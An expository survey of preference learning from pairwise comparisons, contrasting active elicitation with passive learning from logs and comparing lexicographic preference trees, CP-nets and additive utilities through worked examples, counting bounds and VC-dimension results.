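# Active and passive preference learning from pairwise comparisons

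## Asking for comparisons and learning from recorded ones

Preference learning is the study of how a computer system can model what a person likes from evidence of their choices. Recommender systems, product configurators and decision-support software rely on such models because they deal with more options than anyone would rank by hand. A common form of evidence is the pairwise comparison, a statement of which of two options a person prefers. Most people find it easy to compare two things, but each comparison carries little information, so a good model can need many. In active elicitation, the system chooses which comparisons to ask the person to make, usually based on earlier answers. In passive learning, it fits a model to comparisons it did not choose, such as those from a shop's record of past purchases.

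In *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants to buy a computer from a website. The computers have three attributes, or features that take one of a few values: type (laptop or desktop), colour (yellow or black) and disc drive (a writer or a read-only drive). An outcome is an option with one value for every attribute, such as a yellow laptop with a writer. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, which form 28 pairs. Twelve of these pairs are swaps, which differ in exactly one attribute, such as the same laptop in yellow and in black. Another twelve differ in two attributes, and four differ in all three. With ten two-valued attributes, there are 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs.

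The buyer prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, she cares next about colour and prefers yellow, because she doesn't want to bring the usual black machine to a meeting. Among desktops, she cares more about the drive than the colour, and she prefers black. She always prefers a writer to a read-only drive. These preferences determine her whole ranking, from the yellow laptop with a writer at the top to the yellow desktop with a read-only drive at the bottom, but the website has no information about them.

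Suppose the site can choose which pairs to ask her about. It could sort the four laptops with at most five questions, choosing each one based on her earlier answers, and then sort the four desktops with at most five more. The eleventh question compares her least favorite laptop with her favorite desktop, and she picks the laptop. If her preferences are transitive (whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), she must prefer every laptop to every desktop. That settles all 16 laptop-desktop pairs, so the site has the full ranking after at most 11 questions instead of 28. The site could not have written the last question in advance, because her earlier answers determined which two machines to compare.

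She is an easy case. Eight outcomes have 40,320 possible rankings, but fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32,768, so no fifteen-question scheme can identify every possible buyer's ranking. Using fifteen or fewer questions requires an assumption about the form of her preferences, such as the ones built into lexicographic preference trees (LP-trees) and conditional preference networks (CP-nets).

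Now suppose the site may not ask her questions and has only a log. Last year it showed her a yellow laptop with a read-only drive, a black laptop with a writer and a black desktop with a writer, and she bought the yellow laptop. Her purchase gives two comparisons, the yellow laptop over each of the other machines, but no information on how she ranks those two. If the site never stocked a yellow desktop, the log will contain no comparison involving one, however long it gets. Other records are less clear than purchases. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* (2019) separates explicit data, such as answers to queries, from implicit data, such as how a user's time or clicks are spread over a set of options. A long look at a product shows a preference only by a further inference, which may be wrong.

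Theoretical work usually uses a simplified model of recorded comparisons. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat passive data as pairs drawn independently from an unknown distribution, each labelled with the preferred member. In this model, passive learning differs from active elicitation in who controls the distribution. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) defines a passive and an active scheme for a system that must choose among m responses. The passive scheme draws every pair with equal probability, which for eight computers would be 1 in 28, or 3.6%. The active scheme draws one option according to the system's current rule for what to serve, then a second at random from the rest, so the comparisons concentrate on the current favourite. If the rule serves the yellow laptop with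 a writer nine times in ten and the other computers equally often the rest of the time, each pair containing that laptop comes up about 13% of the time and each other pair about 0.4%.

The same model can be used for both passive and active learning. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) runs both its own ranking method and the method it compares against in a passive mode and an active mode.

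In experiments, choosing which questions to ask usually helps, but not always. In a toy classification problem that Settles (2009) presents in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, a model reached 70% accuracy from 30 labels on random points and 90% from 30 labels on points it was unsure about. That problem favors the active method because it has two clean groups and the correct answers don't change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people with messier preferences. When their preferences changed drastically partway through and the options had many features, the active methods did no better than random pairs and sometimes worse, because they relied on comparisons from before the change. When the assumed model was badly wrong, active and random questions performed about the same.

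### Arrangements in between

Many practical methods fall between choosing each question adaptively and learning from comparisons already recorded. For example, a designer can fix a batch of questions before seeing any answers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, review many such designs for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method in which people state how many times better one option is than another. Comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 comparisons. A spanning tree, the smallest set of comparisons that connects all the alternatives directly or indirectly, takes 14. These are enough in principle because the ratios can be multiplied. If A is twice as good as B and B is three times as good as C, then A is six times as good as C. Much less can be inferred from answers that state only which option is better.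 For example, knowing that the yellow laptop beats both the black laptop and the black desktop doesn't determine which of those two is better.

A system can also choose questions in batches, waiting for all the answers to one batch before refitting its model and choosing the next. This makes sense when refitting is slow or several people answer in parallel. Settles notes that choosing the N questions that score best individually tends to work badly because they overlap. For example, if a shopping site's model is uncertain about a user's preferred laptop colour, this method would choose five questions about colour.

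When developers train language models on human feedback, they first assemble and curate pairs of outputs, then collect judgments on them. Ge and colleagues regard this as far closer to active learning than to passive. That seems only partly right. The developers do control which pairs people see, but no answer affects which pair comes next. The active algorithms that Ge and colleagues analyse use each answer to narrow the set of candidate models before picking another pair. A guarantee proved for those algorithms therefore does not automatically cover a curated dataset.

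Adaptive systems differ in where they get their questions. In pool-based selection, the system scores every candidate question in an existing stock and asks the best one; for the website, the pool would be pairs of machines in its catalogue. In stream-based selection, candidates arrive one at a time and the system decides immediately whether to ask each one. In query synthesis, the system constructs the question from scratch. This gives it the most freedom, but it can produce questions that people can't answer. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a network learning to read handwriting generated images for people to label, and many of the images contained no recognisable character. This is less of a problem for the website, because a buyer can picture a yellow desktop even if nobody makes one.

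Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*. Scoring a pool is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items (1,000 items make 499,500 pairs), so their method first computes an ideal pair directly, in a continuous space of item features. If it can show only real items, it then looks for the existing pair that loses the least information relative to the ideal one. Replacing each item in the ideal pair with its nearest real neighbour can fail, because the pair's informativeness depends on how the two items relate to each other, and separate replacements can lose that relationship. They argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or completely different, so their method also steers away from such pairs.

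### Membership and equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) sets out a vocabulary for learning by asking questions and illustrates it with a comparison problem, in which the learner must identify the set of all pairs of poker hands where the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner presents one pair of hands, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and receives a one-bit answer, yes or no (here no). In an equivalence query, the learner presents an entire hypothesis, for instance that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The reply is either yes, or no with a counterexample, which is a pair of hands that the hypothesis gets wrong. The learner cannot choose the counterexample, and a method counts as successful only if it works whichever one it receives.

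Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, apply this to preferences. Their membership query is a question about whether the person prefers one given outcome to another. An answer of "no" does not imply the reverse preference, because the person may be unable to rank the two outcomes, whereas Booth and colleagues assume that the buyer can always choose. In an equivalence query, the website would propose a complete model, such as "laptop before desktop, then yellow before black, then writer before read-only", and the buyer would object that she prefers a black desktop to a yellow one with the same drive.

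In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its whole model is correct, which no real customer can check. Settles sees few practical uses for such queries because an expert who could confirm an exact description could have written it. Koriche and Zanuttini nonetheless build on them, because they read them as "a form of passive elicitation". A failed equivalence query gives the learner only a comparison that it did not choose and that contradicts its current model, and ordinary data can supply such a comparison. Offline, the system goes through its log until it finds a recorded choice that the model gets wrong, revises the model and starts again, stopping when it finds no more contradictions. Online, it watches the person and treats every choice that goes against its prediction as a counterexample. Because the learning algorithm must handle any counterexample, the largest number of equivalence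 queries it could need in theory also limits how many passes through the log it needs and how many wrong predictions it makes.

The running example mixes both kinds of query. A domestic robot lays out an evening outfit for its owner, Susan, who is late and has time to change at most one item. If she exchanges the white shirt for the red one, the robot gets a counterexample in the form of a swap, without having asked for anything. The next morning it may ask her a few membership queries to find out what the choice of shirt depends on.

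A log can be less useful than the equivalence queries it replaces, or more useful. If no comparison in the log contradicts the model, that shows only that the model fits the log. Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a set of randomly drawn labelled examples and accepts the hypothesis if it agrees with them all. To be 95% sure of ending with a model that errs on at most 10% of such examples, 37 draws are enough for the first hypothesis and 44 for the second, with about seven more for each one after that. This guarantee covers only examples from the same source. However, random examples can be more helpful than the theory's counterexamples, which may be as unhelpful as possible. Angluin describes the problem of identifying one unknown string among all binary strings of length n. A learner with equivalence queries alone may need 2ⁿ − 1 of them, while the number of random examples sufficient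 for an approximately correct answer grows only in proportion to n. So Koriche and Zanuttini's proof that equivalence queries alone are not enough for CP-nets is strong evidence about badly chosen logs and weaker evidence about typical ones.

### Predicting, recovering and choosing

The number of comparisons needed depends on the goal, and Ge and colleagues distinguish two. The first is to predict the person's preferences on new pairs, with error measured as the probability of getting a freshly drawn pair wrong. The second is to recover the model itself, which in their work means the weights of a linear utility, a score that multiplies each of an outcome's features by a weight and adds up the results.

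A model can predict every comparison correctly and still have the wrong weights. Suppose a second buyer, who likes yellow and a writer on any machine, gives 0.55 points for a laptop, 0.30 for yellow and 0.15 for a writer. A model with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 ranks the eight computers in the same order, so it predicts all 28 comparisons correctly, and no error-free answer about these machines could show that its weights are wrong. The site would need more finely graded options to detect the error, which is one reason why Ge and colleagues let their active learner construct its own pairs. The gap between predicting comparisons and recovering the model is narrower for purely ordinal models such as CP-nets, because recovering such a model just means getting every pair right.

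Someone who only wants to buy a computer needs less than either. If every answer is error-free, they can find the best of eight options in seven questions by comparing the winner so far with each new option. With 15 options this takes 14 questions, while comparing every pair takes 105. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek base their method on this difference, since comparisons among clearly inferior alternatives contribute little to the choice. High predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee the right choice either. A model that orders 27 of the 28 pairs among eight computers correctly is 96% accurate, but it recommends the wrong computer if the pair it gets wrong is the top two.

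These counts assume that the buyer never slips. The usual way to drop that assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every outcome a utility u and makes the chance of preferring a to b depend on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A utility advantage of 1 raises an option's chance to 73%, an advantage of 2 to 88% and an advantage of 3 to 95%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences. Ge and colleagues treat the model as one of a family in which a person compares true utilities plus random noise. Logistic noise gives the Bradley–Terry model, and Gaussian noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

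Ge and colleagues stress that noise of a known form is useful, because how often a person prefers a to b then reveals how much she prefers it. Under Bradley–Terry, the second buyer would pick a laptop over an otherwise identical desktop 63% of the time with her true weights and 67% of the time with the false ones. Noisy answers can therefore distinguish two models that error-free answers could not. But telling 63% from 67% with any confidence takes several hundred independent answers to the same question, which is more than any customer would give.

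## Choosing the form of the model and counting what it costs to learn

A system can only learn preferences that its model can represent, so the designer has to choose the form of the model before asking questions or using logged comparisons. This choice also determines how many rankings the system must tell apart, and therefore how many comparisons it needs.

### Utilities that add up

The second buyer's linear utility gives a computer 0.55 points for being a laptop, 0.30 for being yellow and 0.15 for having a writer, and more points are better. If an attribute has more than two values, each value gets its own number, and the model is usually called an additive utility. Because the points add up, two small advantages can outweigh a large one. If the weights were instead 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, a yellow desktop with a writer (0.55) would beat a black laptop with a read-only drive (0.45).

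This works only if a preference between two options does not depend on the attributes that have the same value in both, a condition that *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls preferential independence. The buyer who wants yellow laptops but black desktops violates it. When the drives are the same, she prefers a yellow laptop to a black one but a black desktop to a yellow one, so the weight for yellow would have to be both positive and negative.

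A menu in Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012), in *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, has the same problem. A diner chooses beef or fish, red or white wine, and mustard or lemon. With red wine and mustard the diner would rather have beef, but with white wine and lemon the diner would rather have fish. No pair of fixed scores for beef and fish can produce both preferences. Scores for combinations can:

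| | Red wine | White wine | Lemon | Mustard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Fish | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

This model adds a score for how well the wine suits the dish to a score for how well the condiment suits the dish. Beef with red wine and mustard gets 5 + 7 = 12, fish with white wine and lemon gets 4 + 5 = 9, and fish with red wine and mustard gets 3. The model is a generalized additive utility, usually shortened to GAI (for generalized additive independence). It adds up tables over small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap, as they do here because both include the dish. In symbols, u(o) = Σ u_Z(o[Z]), where each Z is a group of attributes and o[Z] is the part of the outcome o that concerns that group. The degree of the model is the number of attributes in its largest group, which is two here.

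A GAI model with one table per attribute is an ordinary additive utility. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out that a GAI model can also be a "flat" utility with no internal structure, in which one table gives every outcome its own number. Such a table can reproduce any ranking, so the practical issue is how large the tables have to be. For ten two-valued attributes, a linear utility has 10 weights, a model with nine overlapping pairs of attributes has 36 table entries, and a flat utility has 1,024. Splitting the utility into smaller tables sometimes saves few entries. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, describe a car buyer who matches the body colour to the make and the seat colour to the body. With three makes, three body colours and two seat colours, the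 two tables have 9 + 6 = 15 entries, compared with 18 for a flat table.

The entries in GAI tables are hard to interpret. In the menu, adding 3 to both beef entries in the wine table and subtracting 3 from both beef entries in the condiments table leaves the total for every meal unchanged. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) shows that the same utility function has infinitely many such decompositions. So a system can't just ask the diner what beef with red wine is worth, because the answer depends on an arbitrary split between the tables. Herin and colleagues make the split unique by requiring every table to average to zero over each of its attributes.

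### Lexicographic preference trees

An LP-tree decides between two outcomes by the most important attribute on which they differ and ignores everything less important, rather than adding up values across attributes. The tree for the buyer of yellow laptops puts type first (laptop preferred). For laptops, colour comes next (yellow preferred), then drive (writer preferred). For desktops, drive comes next (writer preferred), then colour (black preferred).

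In the definition Booth and colleagues use, each node of the tree carries one attribute and a small table of local preferences over its values. Every attribute appears exactly once on each path from the root to a leaf. A node has either a single branch for both values or a separate branch for each. To compare two computers, the system starts at the root and follows the branches that fit both until it reaches an attribute on which they differ. The table at that node determines which computer is preferred.

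Both the importance order of the attributes and the local preferences in the tree may depend on more important attributes. Importance is conditional if the order varies between branches, as it does for this buyer, who puts colour second for laptops and drive second for desktops. Local preferences are conditional if the better value varies, as her preferred colour does. Booth and colleagues also consider fixed local preferences, which are given to the system before learning starts; for a price attribute, a designer might assume that cheaper is better. Local preferences can therefore be conditional, unconditional or fixed, and importance can be conditional or unconditional, which gives six classes of LP-tree.

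A local preference may not depend on a *less* important attribute. Suppose type were the most important attribute, but the buyer preferred laptops among yellow machines and desktops among black ones. The model could not then rank a yellow laptop against a black desktop, because the rule for yellow machines would put the laptop first and the rule for black machines would put the desktop first.

When attributes have two values, the attribute at the root of an LP-tree splits the ranking in half, so all the outcomes in the top half must share its preferred value. With weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the top four computers are three laptops and a yellow desktop with a writer. These four have no attribute value in common, so no LP-tree produces that ranking. The menu ranking fails the same test. But a linear utility can reproduce any LP-tree whose importance and local preferences are both unconditional.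 For three attributes, weights of 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because 4 exceeds 2 + 1. Counting only rankings without ties, three two-valued attributes allow 48 unconditional lexicographic rankings and 96 linear ones.

Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, define LP-trees more broadly, allowing a node to hold several attributes. In their example, one node ranks combinations of city and transport for a traveller who would rather fly to their second-choice city than drive to their favourite. With large enough nodes, an LP-tree can represent any ranking, since a single node could hold every attribute and list all the outcomes in order. Such a tree is a flat list, like the single-table GAI model. From here on, "LP-tree" means a tree with one attribute per node.

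### Conditional preference networks

A CP-net represents preferences without ranking attributes by importance. It has a node for each attribute, with arrows to that node from its parents, the attributes that its preferred value depends on. Each node has a table with one rule for every combination of its parents' values. In Koriche and Zanuttini's example about evening clothes, Susan prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, all else equal. She prefers a red shirt to a white one if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't, again all else equal.

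Because a rule holds only "all else equal", it can directly compare only options that differ in one attribute. Comparing options that differ in more than one takes a chain of single changes. Suppose Susan is wearing a white jacket, black trousers and a red shirt. Changing to a white shirt is an improvement because the jacket and trousers don't match, and then changing to a black jacket is another improvement. So with black trousers, she must prefer a black jacket and white shirt to a white jacket and red shirt.

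Sometimes no chain exists in either direction. One example is a black jacket with white trousers and a white jacket with black trousers, both worn with a white shirt. To switch between these outfits, Susan would have to give up one black item to gain the other, and the CP-net has no rule for whether the jacket or the trousers matter more, so the outfits are incomparable. A pair can also be incomparable because a table is missing a rule. In Koriche and Zanuttini's other example, Susan books flights to conferences and has no strict preference between direct and indirect daytime flights, so the table has no rule for that case. They distinguish this from indifference, which would be a positive statement that the two are equally good.

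Koriche and Zanuttini measure the size of a CP-net as its number of rules plus its number of arrows. The evening clothes need one rule for the jacket, one for the trousers and four for the shirt, plus two arrows, for a size of 8. Susan also owns coats, hats and shoes, but her preferences don't involve them, so they add nothing to the size. This matters for recommender systems, which may describe products with thousands of attributes when a buyer cares about only a few. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, count only the rules, so they would give Susan's network a size of 6.

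A CP-net cannot express all of the computer buyer's preferences. Hers has four rules (laptop over desktop, writer over read-only, yellow for laptops, black for desktops) and one arrow, from type to colour. It ranks 22 of the 28 pairs of computers correctly and leaves the other six incomparable. One of those six pairs is a black laptop with a read-only drive and a black desktop with a writer. She would take the laptop without hesitation, but CP-net rules only compare computers with all else equal, so none can state that she prefers any laptop to any desktop. Fargier and Mengin give the smallest example of this limitation, a lexicographic ranking of four outcomes on two attributes. No set of all-else-equal rules about single attributes reproduces that ranking, because the middle two outcomes differ on both attributes and any chain between them would have to pass through the best outcome or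 the worst.

Most work on CP-nets also requires the network to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start. This guarantees that no outcome is preferred to itself, but it excludes some ordinary tastes. If Susan wanted her jacket and trousers to be different colours, her preferred colour for each would depend on the colour of the other, and Koriche and Zanuttini note that no acyclic CP-net can represent this. A GAI utility can represent this preference with one table over the pair. Bigot and colleagues also object that acyclic CP-nets can't represent most complete rankings.

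CP-nets can also need many rules to express a simple preference. Suppose a person wants an optional extra on a product if ten conditions all hold, and otherwise prefers to go without it. Eleven short statements describe this, one for the case where they all hold and one for each condition that might fail. In the corresponding example in Fargier and Mengin, the CP-net has to list every combination of conditions, which for ten conditions means 1,024 rules.

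The forms also differ in how hard they are to use once learned. Comparing two outcomes takes only addition with a utility and a walk down one path with an LP-tree. In a CP-net, a swap takes one table lookup, but other pairs may need a long search for a chain of improvements. Fargier and Mengin list earlier proofs that this search is NP-hard even for quite restricted acyclic networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The search stays quick when no attribute has more than one parent. The best outcome is easy to find in any acyclic CP-net by going through the attributes in the order of the arrows and giving each its preferred value.

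### The counting bound

Each of these restrictions is useful because it reduces the number of possible rankings. The argument that ruled out fifteen questions for eight computers applies to any number of items. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, so q answers can distinguish at most 2^q rankings. To identify one ranking among N with certainty, a system needs at least log₂ N questions in the worst case, however it chooses them.

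An LP-tree over three two-valued attributes, with both importance and local preferences conditional, has 3 choices for the root and 2 for the next attribute on each of the two branches. The last attribute is then forced, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 importance structures. The full tree has seven nodes, each with two possible local preferences, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to fill them in. N is therefore 12 × 128 = 1,536 rankings, about 4% of the 40,320 possible. Since log₂ 1,536 ≈ 10.6, at least 11 questions are necessary.

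Booth and colleagues derive the general formulas for n attributes. An unconditional importance order adds log₂(n!) bits. A conditional one adds g(n), the sum of 2^k × log₂(n − k) for k from 0 to n − 1, because the full tree has 2^k nodes at depth k, each with n − k attributes left to choose. Fixed local preferences add no bits, unconditional ones add n, and conditional ones add 2^n − 1, one for each node of the tree.

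| Local preferences | Importance | Bits, 3 attributes | Bits, 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Unconditional | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Unconditional | Unconditional | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Fixed | Conditional | 3.6 | 746.7 |
| Unconditional | Conditional | 6.6 | 756.7 |
| Conditional | Unconditional | 9.6 | 1,044.8 |
| Conditional | Conditional | 10.6 | 1,769.7 |
| Any ranking | (no tree) | 15.3 | 8,769.0 |

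For ten attributes, the minimum is about 32 questions if the whole tree is unconditional, 1,045 if only the local preferences are conditional, 1,770 if importance is conditional too, and 8,769 for an arbitrary ranking of the 1,024 outcomes. At ten seconds a question, that is about five minutes, three hours, five hours and a full day. Bigot and colleagues suggest that a session with an online product configurator should last at most 20 minutes, enough time for 120 questions at that pace. For LP-trees, Booth and colleagues describe questioning procedures that reach the minimum, apart from rounding.

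Linear utilities on ten attributes also have a fairly low counting bound. They include every unconditional lexicographic ranking, so they need at least 32 bits. The upper limit comes from treating the ten weights as a point in ten-dimensional space. Each comparison cuts the space in two, according to which outcome scores higher. There are 29,524 distinct cuts, and they can divide the space into at most about 2^116 regions, each with its own ranking. The counting bound for finding the ranking, though not the weights, is therefore between 32 and 117 questions.

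A model that needs few bits can leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. If no attribute has a parent, a CP-net on ten binary attributes needs ten bits, one for the better value of each, but it ranks only 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or 11%. An unconditional LP-tree needs 22 more bits to specify the attributes' order of importance, which lets it rank every pair.

### VC dimension

The counting bound assumes that the system can choose its questions. For a system that learns from a log, the usual measure is the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of pairs for which a class of models can fit every possible pattern of answers. If a class can fit every pattern on a set of pairs, seeing some of the answers doesn't help predict the rest. When the examples are random, the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

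Unconditional LP-trees on n attributes have a VC dimension of exactly n, which is 3 for the computers and 10 for ten attributes. Three swaps, one each in type, colour and drive, can be answered in eight combinations, and some tree fits each of them because the preferred value of each attribute can be set separately. With a second colour swap, so that one is between laptops and the other between desktops, no unconditional tree can favour yellow in one and black in the other. Booth and colleagues cite a proof by Schmitt and Martignon that for any set of more than n pairs, some combination of answers fits no unconditional tree. The VC dimension is also n for linear utilities with one weight per two-valued attribute.

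Booth and colleagues prove that LP-trees with conditional local preferences have a VC dimension of 2^n − 1, or 1,023 for ten attributes. It is at least this large because we can choose one pair of outcomes for each node of the full tree, so that the node's table decides that pair, and each table can be set either way without affecting the others. No class of transitive preferences over 2^n outcomes can have a larger VC dimension. If we draw the outcomes as dots and join the two members of each pair with a line, any 2^n lines must contain a loop. The answers could then run round the loop, for example with a preferred to b, b to c and c to a, and no transitive preference fits them.

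By the same argument, the class of all possible rankings also has VC dimension 2^n − 1, which is 1,023 for n = 10, since any 1,023 pairs that form no loop can be ordered in every combination. Assuming a conditional LP-tree therefore cuts the minimum number of questions for an active learner from 8,769 to 1,770 or fewer, but by this measure it does not reduce the amount of data a passive learner needs. Booth and colleagues call their result "rather negative", though they add that decision trees, a standard machine learning tool, have a VC dimension of the same order and still work very well in practice. The VC dimension describes the hardest target and the least helpful data, and real buyers' preferences and choices may be easier to learn from.

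Alanazi and colleagues calculate the VC dimension of CP-nets only over swaps, which are pairs of alternatives that differ in one attribute. They justify this partly on the ground that people find such pairs easier to compare. Acyclic CP-nets over n attributes, with no limit on parents, again have a VC dimension of 2^n − 1. If each attribute may have at most k parents, the VC dimension is at least (n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1, which is also the largest number of rules such a network can contain. For ten attributes, this gives 10 with no parents, at least 19 with one, at least 35 with two and at least 63 with three. Limiting the number of parents therefore helps a passive learner in a way that the LP-tree structure alone does not.

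These figures replace an earlier lower bound by Koriche and Zanuttini, which Alanazi and colleagues found to be wrong unless k is much smaller than n. Koriche and Zanuttini's construction gives each attribute in a chosen group k parents from outside the group, so at least k attributes must be outside it. For ten attributes with up to nine parents each and all 45 possible arrows, their formula assumes a group of five, which leaves only five attributes to supply nine parents. The formula gives 2,465, more than twice the maximum of 1,023 for any transitive preference. The correction matters less for sparse networks, which are the ones a system could realistically learn.

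The VC dimension also limits active learners that use equivalence queries. The counting bound doesn't cover them, because a counterexample can carry more than one bit. They need at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times the VC dimension in membership and equivalence queries combined, by a general theorem that both papers rely on. For unrestricted acyclic CP-nets on ten attributes, that is at least 425 queries.

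### When the person doesn't fit the model

All these savings depend on the person's preferences having the assumed form. If they don't, the system will learn a wrong model, and more comparisons won't correct it. For the buyer who wants yellow laptops but black desktops, the best unconditional LP-tree and the best linear utility each get 25 of the 28 pairs right, while the full conditional tree gets all 28. With three attributes, the unconditional tree takes at least 6 questions to learn and the conditional tree at least 11, and most designers would probably accept the extra five. With ten attributes, the minimums are 32 and 1,770, and 1,770 is more than any shopping site can ask.

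How much the errors matter depends on which machines are in stock. One of the best unconditional trees for this buyer compares machines by type first, then by colour with yellow preferred, then by drive. All three of its mistakes are about pairs of desktops. A site that always has laptops in stock would therefore always recommend the right machine. A site that sells only desktops would get three of the six pairs wrong using the same tree, and would recommend a yellow machine to a buyer who wants a black one.

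As a compromise between these extremes, Booth and colleagues suggest trees that are conditional in the top two levels and unconditional below. With ten attributes, such a tree has 35 local preferences, and each of its four lower branches can order the remaining eight attributes differently. The counting bound is 106 questions, which would just fit into the 20-minute session. CP-nets with at most two parents per attribute and GAI utilities of degree two limit the dependencies in a similar way. Liu and Truszczynski (2015), in *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees over Combinatorial Domains*, limit the size of the tree itself and study how to find one within that limit that fits the data. Another reason to keep models small, according to Herin and colleagues, is that a person can follow the explanation of a recommendation only if the model behind it is simple.

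This buyer picks a yellow laptop over a black one with the same drive, and then a black desktop over a yellow one. These two answers are enough to show that she doesn't fit an unconditional model. But an efficient questioning procedure for unconditional trees needs to find the preferred colour only once. It would not ask about desktops after the first answer, so it would produce a wrong model without detecting the error.

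## Fitting a model to comparisons already recorded

A system that learns from a log can detect the mismatch that the questioning procedure missed. If the log contains both of the buyer's colour choices, an algorithm that searches for an unconditional tree to fit them will find none. Booth and colleagues describe such an algorithm for LP-trees.

### Growing a lexicographic tree

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it never revises a choice. It starts at the root with every comparison undecided. At each node it looks for an attribute not yet used on that branch, and a local preference on that attribute, that contradict none of the undecided comparisons. For example, a comparison contradicts a preference for yellow if the buyer chose a black machine over a yellow one. The algorithm labels the node with the attribute and preference, drops every comparison whose options differ on that attribute (the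 node now decides them), and moves to the next node. If no remaining attribute works, it reports failure.

If importance may be conditional, the algorithm can split the tree below a node and send each undecided comparison down the branch that matches it.

Booth and colleagues try the algorithm on five of the computer buyer's choices:

1. a yellow laptop with a writer over a black laptop with a writer
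2. a black desktop with a writer over a yellow desktop with a writer
3. a yellow laptop with a read-only drive over a black laptop with a read-only drive
4. a black desktop with a read-only drive over a yellow desktop with a read-only drive
5. a black desktop with a writer over a yellow desktop with a read-only drive

Suppose the algorithm may build only unconditional trees and tries the attributes in the order type, colour, drive. Type can go at the root because every pair contains two machines of the same type, so no comparison contradicts it. For the same reason, type doesn't decide any of the comparisons, so the algorithm picks a preference arbitrarily, say for laptops. Colour fails at the next node because the buyer chose yellow laptops but black desktops. Drive works there, with a preference for writers, and decides the fifth comparison. Colour is then the only attribute left, and the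 comparisons still conflict on it, so the algorithm reports failure.

With conditional local preferences, the algorithm can use colour at the second node. It prefers yellow for laptops and black for desktops, which agrees with all five comparisons. It then completes the tree by adding drive at the bottom with an arbitrary preference.

Putting type at the root helps even though it decides none of the comparisons, because colour can depend on type only if type is above it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning various classes of models of lexicographic orderings*, Booth and colleagues suggest barring attributes that decide nothing, at least for unconditional trees. For conditional trees, that rule would make the algorithm fail on this log, because it would have to start with drive, and a colour preference that depends only on drive can't explain why she chose yellow for one machine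 with a writer and black for another.

The finished tree fits the recorded comparisons but is not the buyer's real tree. If both arbitrary preferences happen to be right, it orders 27 of the 28 pairs of computers correctly, and its only mistake is putting a black desktop with a read-only drive above a yellow desktop with a writer. If both are wrong, it orders only 7 pairs correctly but still agrees with all five comparisons. Booth and colleagues note that the algorithm could stop building a branch once no comparisons are left for that branch to decide. Computers that differ only in their drives would then stay unranked, but the preference at the root would still be arbitrary.

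They also give a log from which the algorithm builds the buyer's real tree. Between laptops, she picks yellow with a writer over black with a writer, and over yellow with a read-only drive. Between desktops, she picks yellow with a writer over black with a read-only drive, black with a writer over yellow with a read-only drive, and black over yellow when both have read-only drives. After splitting on type, the algorithm puts colour first for laptops. For desktops, it puts drive first and colour below, because two of the choices conflict on colour. The laptop order is partly luck, because putting drive first would have fitted those choices equally well and the algorithm happened to try colour first.

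### Dead ends

Booth and colleagues prove that, in five of their six classes of LP-tree, the greedy algorithm finds a tree that fits the log whenever one exists, even though it never revises a choice. Suppose some tree that fits has drive at the current node, but the algorithm chooses colour. We can move colour up to the current node in that tree and keep the other attributes in the same order. Colour now decides every undecided pair that differs in colour, and it decides them correctly, because the algorithm chooses an attribute only if it contradicts none of the undecided pairs. When two machines have the same colour, the position of colour makes no difference, so the same attribute decides between them as before. The rearranged tree therefore also fits the log, and the algorithm can still reach it.

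The exception is the class with conditional importance and unconditional local preferences, when the system has to learn those local preferences. The preferred colour must be the same on every branch of such a tree, but moving colour up on one branch may require yellow to be the preferred colour when another branch requires black.

This happens with four choices by another buyer. For laptops, the buyer picks yellow with a writer over black with a read-only drive, and yellow with a writer over yellow with a read-only drive. For desktops, the buyer picks black with a read-only drive over yellow with a writer, and black with a writer over yellow with a read-only drive. One tree that fits these choices ranks black above yellow and writers above read-only drives throughout, with drive more important than colour for laptops and colour more important than drive for desktops. The algorithm may start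 with the laptop branch, try colour first and set yellow as the preferred colour, because the only laptop comparison that involves colour favours yellow. On the desktop branch, both choices then contradict the preference for yellow, and they disagree about drive, so neither attribute works. Starting with the desktop branch would have avoided the problem, but the algorithm has no way to determine that in advance.

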